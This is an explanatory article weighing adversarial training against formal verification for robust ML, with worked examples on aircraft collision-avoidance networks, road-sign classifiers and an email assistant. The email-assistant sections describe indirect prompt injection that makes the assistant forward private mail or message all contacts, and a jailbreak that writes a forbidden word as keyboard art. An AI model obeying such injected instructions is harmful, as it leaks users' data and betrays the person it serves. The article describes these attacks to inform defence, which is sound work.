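# Choosing among techniques for making AI systems robust: adversarial training, formal verification and their combination

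## The choice and the terms needed to state it

In machine learning, robustness is the ability of a model to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs are unusual or when someone has tampered with them. Most models are less robust than their ordinary test scores suggest. Researchers showed in 2004 that tampered inputs could fool the linear classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to generate such inputs for neural networks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The same source, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. Researchers have developed several ways to make a model harder to mislead. All of them have drawbacks, usually lower accuracy or more computing time, and a technique that suits one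 product can be useless for another.

### Three systems

Three systems are used as running examples. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It issues one of five advisories when another aircraft comes close: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the advisory in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware, so engineers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together take less than 3 MB. According to *Reluplex* (2017), an early study in proving properties of these networks, each network takes five numbers (the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the two speeds) and scores each advisory. Robustness here means that a network gives the right advisory at every point in a region of flight situations. For example, *Reluplex* checked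 that a network always advises a strong right turn when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, point out that a wrong advisory could steer an aircraft towards the intruder. The open-source networks they study are still proofs of concept.

The road-sign classifier takes a camera image and outputs the type of sign. It is robust if it still recognizes a stop sign after someone has stuck something on it. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) showed that a single plain black or white sticker in a well-chosen place could make a classifier of US street signs give the wrong answer with up to 90% confidence. The experiment used Street View pictures with the stickers added digitally.

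The email assistant is a language model that reads a user's mail and can use tools, for instance to search the web or send a reply. The user's instructions and the text of strangers' emails reach the model through the same channel, so an attacker can write instructions into an email and wait for the assistant to read it. This method is known as indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues describe injected instructions that make a model forward private mail to the attacker or send the malicious message to everyone in the user's contact list. For this assistant, robustness means doing what the user asked without following instructions contained in the mail.

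### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. One example is a stop sign with stickers added to it. An email with hidden instructions also counts in a looser sense, since the attacker wrote the whole email rather than altering an existing one.

No model can resist every alteration, since a stop sign painted black is legible to no one. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who wants a car to miss a sign, knows nothing about the car's software, and can put printed stickers on the sign. The attacker designs the stickers against publicly available models and hopes they also work on the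 car. The team tested this approach on four commercial car models, in 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle. The stickers had no effect in 28 combinations. In the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, they worked in all three runs.

The overall success rate was thus under 7%, compared with the average of 52% that the papers introducing the attacks had reported against research models. Part of the difference may come from outside the recognition model. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute, so stickers meant to hide a sign from them have to work throughout the approach. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 mph, so they don't establish how the cars behave on a road, but they do show that misleading a model doesn't guarantee misleading the system around it.

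In aviation, a neural network can give sensible-looking answers to single inputs and still make a flight unsafe. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined the prototype's networks in closed loop, meaning together with the motion of the aircraft they steer, and found them unsafe.

The strength of an attack depends on the attacker's knowledge as well as the attacker's tools. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send the model inputs and observe its outputs. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger attacks. A robustness figure is therefore suspect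 if the defence wasn't tested against an adaptive attack.

### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers usually describe how much an attacker can change an image by a single number, the perturbation budget ε. A norm measures the size of an alteration, and ε is the largest size the threat model allows. Three common norms are ℓ∞, the largest change to any one pixel value; ℓ2, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images; and ℓ0, the number of pixel values changed.

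A common budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Digital images store each pixel's colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. A value of 100, for example, can become anything from 92 to 108. A person would hardly notice, but the attacker may change all the values at once and independently. Even a tiny image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values across its three colour channels, and with 17 options for each there are about 10^3,780 altered versions. Nobody can test them all, so it matters a great deal whether a robustness figure is based on attacks or on proof.

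Some attacks also fall outside the budget. A white sticker on a dark part of a sign changes few pixels, but it changes them by nearly the full range, so a guarantee at 8/255 doesn't cover it. The idea of a small change hardly applies to the email assistant. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The chatbot then gives harmful information that it refuses to give when the word is in plain English. The two requests mean the same thing, but their strings of characters have almost nothing in common.

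### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a model gets right. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the attacks tested. Certified accuracy is the share it gets right and for which a proof exists that no change within the budget can alter the answer.

Behind the two robust figures stands a quantity that is rarely known exactly: the share of inputs on which the model really does withstand every allowed change. Attacks can miss a weakness, so empirical robust accuracy can only be too high. Proof methods can fail to prove something true, so certified accuracy can only be too low. For the same model, inputs and budget, this gives

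certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for networks that classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. The networks came from certified training, which includes provable bounds in the quantity that training minimises so that the finished model is easier to verify. A verification program then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images.

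| Budget (ℓ∞) | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |

Adding the undecided images to the certified ones gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy. At 8/255, true robust accuracy falls in a narrow range, between 35.49% and 36.83%. It also follows that for at least 20% of the images, the network gives the right label but an adversarial example exists. For the wide network at 2/255, the range is much broader, from 60.28% to 74.61%, and a faster verifier might raise the certified accuracy without any change to the network.

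Errors in the other direction are harder to detect. One benchmark in the same competition contains deliberately planted weaknesses that are hard to find with standard attacks. An evaluator who relied on those attacks would report an empirical robust accuracy that is too high for such a network.

### Attacks, faults and shifts

Inputs can also become corrupted or change without an attacker. Lenses get dirty, sensors fail, and the conditions in which a model is used may differ from those that produced its training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Ladner and colleagues include a network trained on German road signs that correctly classified 96.45% of German test signs. On the types of sign that the countries share, it correctly classified 88.17% of Belgian signs and 81.50% of Chinese signs.

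The two problems call for different reasoning because an attacker searches for the worst case, whereas weather varies by chance. If one image in a million leads to a disastrous error, a car may never meet it by chance, but an attacker needs to find it only once. Conversely, a model that withstands any change of 8/255 per pixel may still misread a foreign sign, which differs from a domestic one by far more than that. The main subject here is hostile inputs to a finished model. (Attackers can also corrupt the training data, a separate problem with its own defences.) The aircraft networks fall under both problems, since a property that holds for every input in a region holds whether a malicious pilot or bad luck produced the situation.

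### The decision

Developers can defend an AI system against hostile inputs in four broad ways. They can use adversarial training, in which they generate attacked inputs during training and teach the model the correct answers. They can prove robustness, mainly through formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a given network satisfies a stated property for every input in a region. They can add safeguards outside the model, such as limited permissions, filtering, human review or monitoring. They can also combine techniques in the hope that the system will stay secure if one of them fails, which security engineers call defence in depth.

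Randomized smoothing, like formal verification, provides guarantees. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a statistical guarantee from the vote among the resulting predictions. A conflict between defences occurs when adding one makes another less effective, which is the obvious concern about combining them.

Anyone who wants a robust system has to choose a set of these measures within a limited budget. The choice depends on which attacks are likely, how much harm each would do, how much each measure reduces accuracy, and how much computing it needs. More than one measure may be necessary, since a review of certification methods cited by Christensen and colleagues found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. The other factors all have to be estimated, and the estimates can be surprising.

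Researchers don't always study the likely attacks. Vassilev and colleagues recount an analysis of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. About 100 were adversarial examples, whose makers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, without optimisation.

Not every adversarial example does harm. *DeepSafe* (2017) reports cases where nearby inputs to one of the ACAS Xu networks produced different advisories. Experts on the system judged them to be border cases of no great importance, presumably because either advisory would have been tolerable. By contrast, an email assistant that forwards a confidential message once has done damage that nobody can undo.

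The drawbacks are easier to measure. In the table above, the standard-width network loses 26 percentage points of clean accuracy when the budget goes from 2/255 to 8/255. A developer might accept that for some uses, but a road-sign classifier that misreads four ordinary signs in ten would be worse than none. Verification also takes time. Ladner and colleagues found that 2,994 of 60,000 checks across six networks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Verification works far better on the five-input aircraft networks, where three programs each settled all 186 standard checks, proving 139 properties and finding violations of the other 47.

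Several parties make this decision, and each controls a different part of it. Developers choose how to train a model and whether to make it verifiable. Deployers choose what it may do. For example, a company that installs an email assistant usually can't retrain the model, but it can require a person to approve every outgoing message. Auditors judge whether the evidence supports the claims. Regulators decide what evidence counts, and some ask for more than others. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for evidence that a model behaves stably across its whole operating domain. Christensen and colleagues note that no finite set of tests can supply this evidence. The American taxonomy is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because that level depends on the use.

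## Train against attacks: the case for adversarial training

Adversarial training changes a developer's routine the least of the four approaches. The developer keeps the same network, data and training software, and only adds an attack on the training images before each update.

Supporters of adversarial training argue that it works on networks far too large to verify and needs no special architecture. Their main argument is that it has held up under attacks that defeated most other empirical defences (those supported only by experiment). *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026), a paper on attacks, describes the empirical robustness of adversarial training as the strongest available.

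### The objective

Training adjusts a network's parameters, written θ, to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y). The loss is a number that is large when the network's output for an image x disagrees with the correct label y. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimising the average of the worst-case losses instead:

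min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over examples and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, for instance every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. If a developer could solve the inner problem exactly and bring the loss close to zero, no allowed change would fool the network on those examples. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate the maximum with an attack.

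### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, Mądry's team ran it on CIFAR-10 images as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign shows, for each value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
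3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the budget to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step until there have been seven moves, then update the network on the result.

In the earlier example, a pixel value of 100 could range from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient always points towards a higher value. It moves to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth move would take it to 109, so the projection brings it back to 108, where it stays.

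The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and PGD climbs only one of them. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. The team conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients won't do much better than PGD. The experiment makes that conjecture reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a rare higher peak.

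Adversarial training requires a strong training attack and a large enough network. The team also trained networks against a one-step attack, and at large perturbation budgets these networks learned to handle only the narrow set of images that attack produced and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task failed under PGD training and gave the same answer to every image.

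A network ten times wider than the standard one reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's empirical robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, so the figure depends considerably on the strength of the attack used to measure it.

### What it costs to train

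An ordinary update takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each step of PGD needs another forward and backward pass because the gradient changes whenever the image does, so the steps have to run one after another. With K attack steps per batch plus the update itself, training takes roughly K + 1 times as long, or about 8 times for seven steps and 11 times for ten. The true factor is a little lower, since an attack step doesn't need gradients for the parameters. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) puts the usual slowdown at more than tenfold.

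Developers reduce the computation in adversarial training when datasets are larger. At the usual resolution, images in ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs, have about fifty times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) used five attack steps on ImageNet and ten passes through the data. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) used forty steps in evaluation but two in training, which therefore took about three times as much computation as ordinary training. The extra computation is needed only during training, so the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same design, which is useful in a car.

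Training for longer can also make a network less robust. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), one network's robust accuracy on test images peaked just after the learning rate was first cut at epoch 100, then fell. Researchers call this robust overfitting. A developer therefore has to test the network against attacks on held-out images throughout training and save the version with the highest robust accuracy.

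### TRADES and the weight between accuracy and robustness

The min-max objective gives a developer no direct way to say how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang's team built a method, TRADES, that does. They started by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs on which some allowed change produces a wrong answer, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so that an allowed change can push them across. TRADES has one term for each:

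min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image x. The second penalises the network when its output for an attacked version x′ differs from its output for x, whether or not either output is correct. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term doesn't use the label, so a developer can also apply it to unlabelled images.

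Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step attack:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points of robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by 5, which few developers would want unless they expected constant attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.1 on a 0–1 scale, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The team suggests that this is because MNIST is the easier task.

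They also give a toy example in which the conflict is unavoidable. The inputs lie on a line divided into stripes of width ε, and the correct label alternates from one stripe to the next. A classifier that learns every stripe makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can push any point into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack. The two goals conflict here only because the correct label changes within the attacker's budget, which seldom happens with photographs.

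### The defences that failed

Many researchers looked for defenses that need less computation than adversarial training. One idea was to detect adversarial examples and reject them. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten such methods and defeated all of them. Against attacks designed for the particular detector, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

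One of the ten defenses trained the network to put adversarial examples in an extra class. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the examples when the attacker didn't know about the extra class. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the defended network, treating the extra class as one more answer to avoid. The attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only 10% larger than on the undefended network.

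The next year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them hindered attacks such as PGD by disrupting the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Some put a step with no usable gradient in front of the network, some added randomness, and some ran such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

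An attacker can counter each of these tricks. If a preprocessing step barely alters the image, the attacker runs it as normal but computes the gradient as if the step weren't there. Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformation). For the long chains, the attacker rewrites the problem in variables that have usable gradients. With these methods, the team fully circumvented six of the seven defences and partly circumvented the other.

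The two defences that didn't depend on spoiled gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry's team kept 47% accuracy under attack, about what its developers had reported. Accuracy fell to zero for four of the other defences.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an evaluation against adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen of these defences and circumvented all of them. They needed no new techniques. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. In several papers, researchers had also claimed that a new defence combined with adversarial training was stronger than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training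 alone, because the attack used in training didn't reliably find adversarial examples.

This evidence is old and concerns small image classifiers, but later work hasn't changed the conclusion. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the same episodes and still counts adversarial training as empirically robust, while listing serious drawbacks. The record is good evidence because the attackers were capable and motivated, though it's weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has tried.

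Defences may soon face more attackers. Tramèr's team argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each has to suit its target. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can write such attacks on their own, described the task as hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025, and models have since become much better at programming. A defence that has survived mainly because few experts had time to attack it will probably not survive much longer. Adversarial training is in a better position because it has been a standard target for nine years.

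### AutoAttack and RobustBench

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which most researchers have since used to test image defences. It runs the strongest practical forms of four attacks: two versions of PGD with different loss functions, a search for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. A network gets credit for an image only if all four fail. The evaluator has no settings to choose, so they can't weaken the test by choosing badly.

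AutoAttack's mixture of attacks lowers scores even on networks that don't hide their gradients. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one robust classifier scored 48.4% against 100 steps of PGD and 42.4% against AutoAttack on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Several others scored two or three points lower against AutoAttack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) considers AutoAttack scores unlikely to be inflated much by hidden gradients, because Square Attack, one of the attacks in the mixture, doesn't need gradients. However, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites complaints that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

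RobustBench is a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results for more than 120 models. Its maintainers think a standard test can mostly replace adaptive attacks if the leaderboard restricts the kinds of model it admits. They also accept adaptive evaluations, and aim to list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. Their view is compatible with the warning from Tramèr's team, because an automatic test works well on a conventional network with useful gradients, and most of the thirteen broken defences were not networks of that kind.

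*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leading models as of July 2026. The last column shows the best clean accuracy of any model with ordinary training.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
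| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All four leaders use a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which developers add to a network after adversarial training. It blocks small variations around the average value of each internal feature, so an attacker has less to exploit. The order at the top is disputable, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different CIFAR-10 network first, but that network was also adversarially trained.

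Progress has been large but may have slowed. On the 1,000 ImageNet photographs in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a robust network from 2020 scored 40.0% against AutoAttack and one from 2022 scored 49.6%. The top model on the leaderboard now scores 62.12% on the leaderboard's own test, but the newest model listed there dates from 2024.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a randomised network that uses no adversarial training. This is slightly above the leaderboard's best, but the two numbers don't establish a ranking because the network was tested with a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages gradients over 20 random draws. Randomised defences have a poor history, and researchers have not yet spent years trying to break this one. If it holds up, the strongest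 argument for adversarial training will be much weaker.

### The price in clean accuracy

The most common objection is that adversarial training makes a model less accurate on clean images. According to Bunzel, robustness papers tend to understate this loss because they compare robust models with one another and not with the ordinary model a company would otherwise use. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 is 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model. It misclassifies 6.4% of them, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary model, or about thirteen times as many. On ImageNet, the accuracy gap is 12.2 points.

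Supporters can answer that the comparison is partly unfair, since the best ordinary models often have better architectures. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap fell from 12.0 to 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 17.9 to 8.5 on ImageNet. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models also rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. But on CIFAR-100 the gap between models with similar architectures is still 17.5 points, which is too large for most products.

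Ordinary models also have almost no robustness to lose. *Beyond Accuracy* found that AutoAttack lowers accuracy to below 10% for nearly all models that had no robust training.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. Suppose that an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong and that all errors do equal harm. By a rough calculation, the robust model then makes fewer errors overall only if attacks make up more than about 7% of inputs on the CIFAR-10 figures, or about 16% on the ImageNet figures. Few products are attacked that often, so the case for adversarial training usually rests on the harm that a successful attack would do. If an error under attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, the CIFAR-10 threshold drops to about 1 input in 1,300.

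### Attacks that training left out

A network learns to resist the changes in S, but other changes may still fool it. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited robustness to attacks in other norms. Mądry's team found that some resistance does carry over. When they tested their ℓ∞-trained networks with ℓ2 attacks, the one for handwritten digits kept good accuracy even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, where the changes could confuse a person. But the same network's accuracy dropped sharply when they raised the ℓ∞ budget beyond the 0.3 used in training.

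One norm can't substitute for another, because each threat model permits attacks that the other forbids. With pixel values on a 0–1 scale, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Conversely, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

A developer can respond by enlarging S to cover more types of attack. They can run one attack of each type on every image and train on whichever produces the highest loss, or train on all of them and average the losses. With m types of attack and K steps for each, the first method takes roughly mK + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Picking one type at random for each batch is faster, but the network then sees fewer attacks of each type. The network also has more to learn with the same capacity,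 and small networks already had difficulty with a single type.

For the road-sign classifier, S should include stickers. The inner attack would then search over their position and colour, with no limit on how much the covered pixels change. A developer who trains at 8/255 because the leaderboard uses that budget has prepared for an attacker who can edit the camera's image, and such an attacker could probably do more harm to the car in other ways. Even a well-chosen S leaves out attacks the developer didn't think of. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) concludes that defences tend to work against particular types of attack and that none covers them all.

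### Language models

The same objective can describe the email assistant. The input x is the user's request and the mail, S is the set of texts a stranger might put in an email, and the loss is high when the model obeys the stranger. Developers train the model to carry on with the user's request or, if the attacker wants harmful information, to refuse.

PGD doesn't transfer directly to text, because a word can't change by a small amount such as 2/255, as a pixel can. One solution is to search for actual text, by swapping words or by having another model write attacks. This gives realistic examples, but the search is slow. The other solution is to attack the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. These can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. This is much faster than searching for text, but the result may not correspond to any text that an attacker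 could send.

Neither solution specifies what S should contain. A person can word the same malicious instruction in countless ways, and two versions can look very different, as in the earlier example of a forbidden word drawn in keyboard characters. A model that resists every attack in its training may therefore fail on a new wording.

Model size is another difficulty. The robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* mostly have between about 20 and 100 million parameters, which is large by the standards of verification, but large language models have billions. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists poor scaling with model size among the drawbacks of adversarial training, and concludes that no present defence is satisfactory for deployed systems that handle both images and text. The success of adversarial training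 on photographs is therefore weak evidence that it would protect the email assistant. The assistant's developer may still want to use it, because it can make known attacks fail more often, but it isn't enough to justify letting the assistant send mail unsupervised.

### No guarantee

Adversarial training does not prove that a model is robust, even within S. The formula guarantees safety only if the developer solves the inner problem exactly, and PGD gives an approximate answer. The CIFAR-10 leader's 75.28% is therefore only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. Chistyakova and Pautov regard this as a reason to doubt empirical methods where safety is critical, since nobody can guarantee that a defence will withstand the next attack.

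Supporters of adversarial training reply that the alternatives have too many drawbacks. Chistyakova and Pautov themselves expect many developers to avoid certified methods, which can slow a system down, restrict its architecture or reduce its accuracy. A system with an unproved robustness of 75% may well protect users better than one with a proved figure half as high.

More computing won't remove the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measured how accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images grows with model size, data and computing, and extrapolated that it levels off near 90%. People also score about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one in ten has changed so much that its original label no longer fits. Reaching that level with the methods of the time would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end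 chips. Better algorithms could reduce the computing needed, but even a network that reached 90% would have no proof of robustness for any single image.

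## Prove robustness: the case for formal verification and certified defences

A proof of robustness covers every change that the threat model allows, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. For example, if an engineer proves that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value alters a network's answer on an image, no future attack within that limit can alter it either. This is the main argument for formal verification, and for certified defences, which are models whose design or training makes such proofs possible.

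Adversarial training offers no such proof, but verification only establishes whether a finished network is robust, and most ordinary networks are not. Developers who want many proofs to succeed also have to change the training or the model.

### Bounds on a small network

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Its neurons use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

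h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

The network gives the right answer as long as the margin h2 − h1 is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.4), h1 is 0.2 and h2 is 0.5, so the margin is 0.3. If an attacker can change x1 and x2 by up to 0.1 each, then x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x2 between 0.3 and 0.5.

The quickest way to bound the margin is to compute the lowest and highest value of each neuron in turn, which gives interval bounds. The difference x1 − x2 lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does h1. The value of x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does h2. The lowest margin these ranges permit is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Since this is negative, interval bounds can't certify the input.

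No attacker can actually reach −0.1. The lowest h2 requires x1 = 0.5 and the highest h1 requires x1 = 0.7, and x1 can't have both values at once. The intervals ignore the fact that both neurons depend on the same inputs. An exact analysis takes it into account. Neither ReLU receives a negative number anywhere in this region, so both leave their numbers unchanged, and the margin is

(x1 + x2 − 0.5) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2 − 0.5.

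Because x2 is at least 0.3, the margin is at least 0.1, and the input is robust.

Linear relaxation is a compromise between the two methods. It bounds each neuron with linear formulas in the inputs instead of fixed numbers, so terms such as x1 can cancel. At a budget of 0.1 this gives the exact answer. At larger budgets x1 − x2 can be negative as well as positive, so the region includes the ReLU's kink. The verifier then bounds the ReLU with straight lines above and below, which loses some precision. The table gives the minimum margin each method can prove for this network.

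| Budget | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation | Exact analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.16 | −0.34 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

The input is still robust at a budget of 0.14, but only exact analysis can prove it. It isn't robust at 0.16, because the perturbed input (0.6, 0.24) is within the budget and has a margin of −0.02.

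Verifiers that use only interval bounds or linear relaxation are incomplete. A positive bound proves robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive because either a real weakness or a loose bound could cause it.

### Complete verifiers

Given enough time, a complete verifier always produces either a proof or a counterexample. One approach is constraint solving. The engineer writes down the network's equations and the condition that the answer is wrong, and a solver searches for an input that satisfies them all. If no such input exists, the network is robust. Each ReLU splits the search into two cases, since its argument is either negative or not. *Reluplex* worked this way. NeuralSAT, a current program, also records which combinations of cases led to a contradiction, so it never tries them again.

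The other main approach, branch and bound, starts with a quick incomplete method. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into parts and bounds each part separately. In the small network with a budget of 0.1, cutting the range of x1 into four equal pieces is enough to prove that the input is robust, because the interval bounds then give a lowest margin of 0.05 in every piece.

A verifier can also split on a neuron. With a budget of 0.14, the uncertain neuron is h1. If x1 is at least x2, the margin is 2·x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.02. If x1 is smaller than x2, h1 is zero and the margin is above 0.42. Both cases are safe, so the proof is complete. But k uncertain neurons can produce up to 2^k combinations of cases. Good bounds settle most of these combinations in large groups, and a verifier's speed depends mainly on how well its bounds do this.

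According to Ladner and colleagues, the best programs now combine branch and bound with linear relaxations computed on graphics processors. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lines used in the relaxations to tighten the bounds.

### Why exact verification is hard

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one, or rules it out, in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Such a method would also solve thousands of other hard problems in polynomial time.

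Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verification is still NP-complete even for networks with a single input and only four neurons per layer, if there can be many layers. Their construction encodes the n yes-or-no variables of a logic puzzle in the base-4 digits of the input, so 2^n candidate solutions lie between 0 and 1. With one neuron per layer, verification becomes easy.

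*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) derived a lower bound of n^Ω(d) on the running time of exact verification, where d is the number of inputs and n grows with the number of neurons. This implied that examining the network's linear pieces one by one was close to the best possible method. The derivation assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs time exponential in its number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so the derivation no longer supports the lower bound. The bound may still be true, and researchers are looking for other ways to derive such bounds, for example in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026). The NP-completeness result does not depend on the hypothesis and still holds.

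The refutation probably won't make verifiers faster. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the new 3-SAT algorithms help with problems that translate into 3-SAT without adding many variables. A network computes with real numbers, which take many yes-or-no variables to represent.

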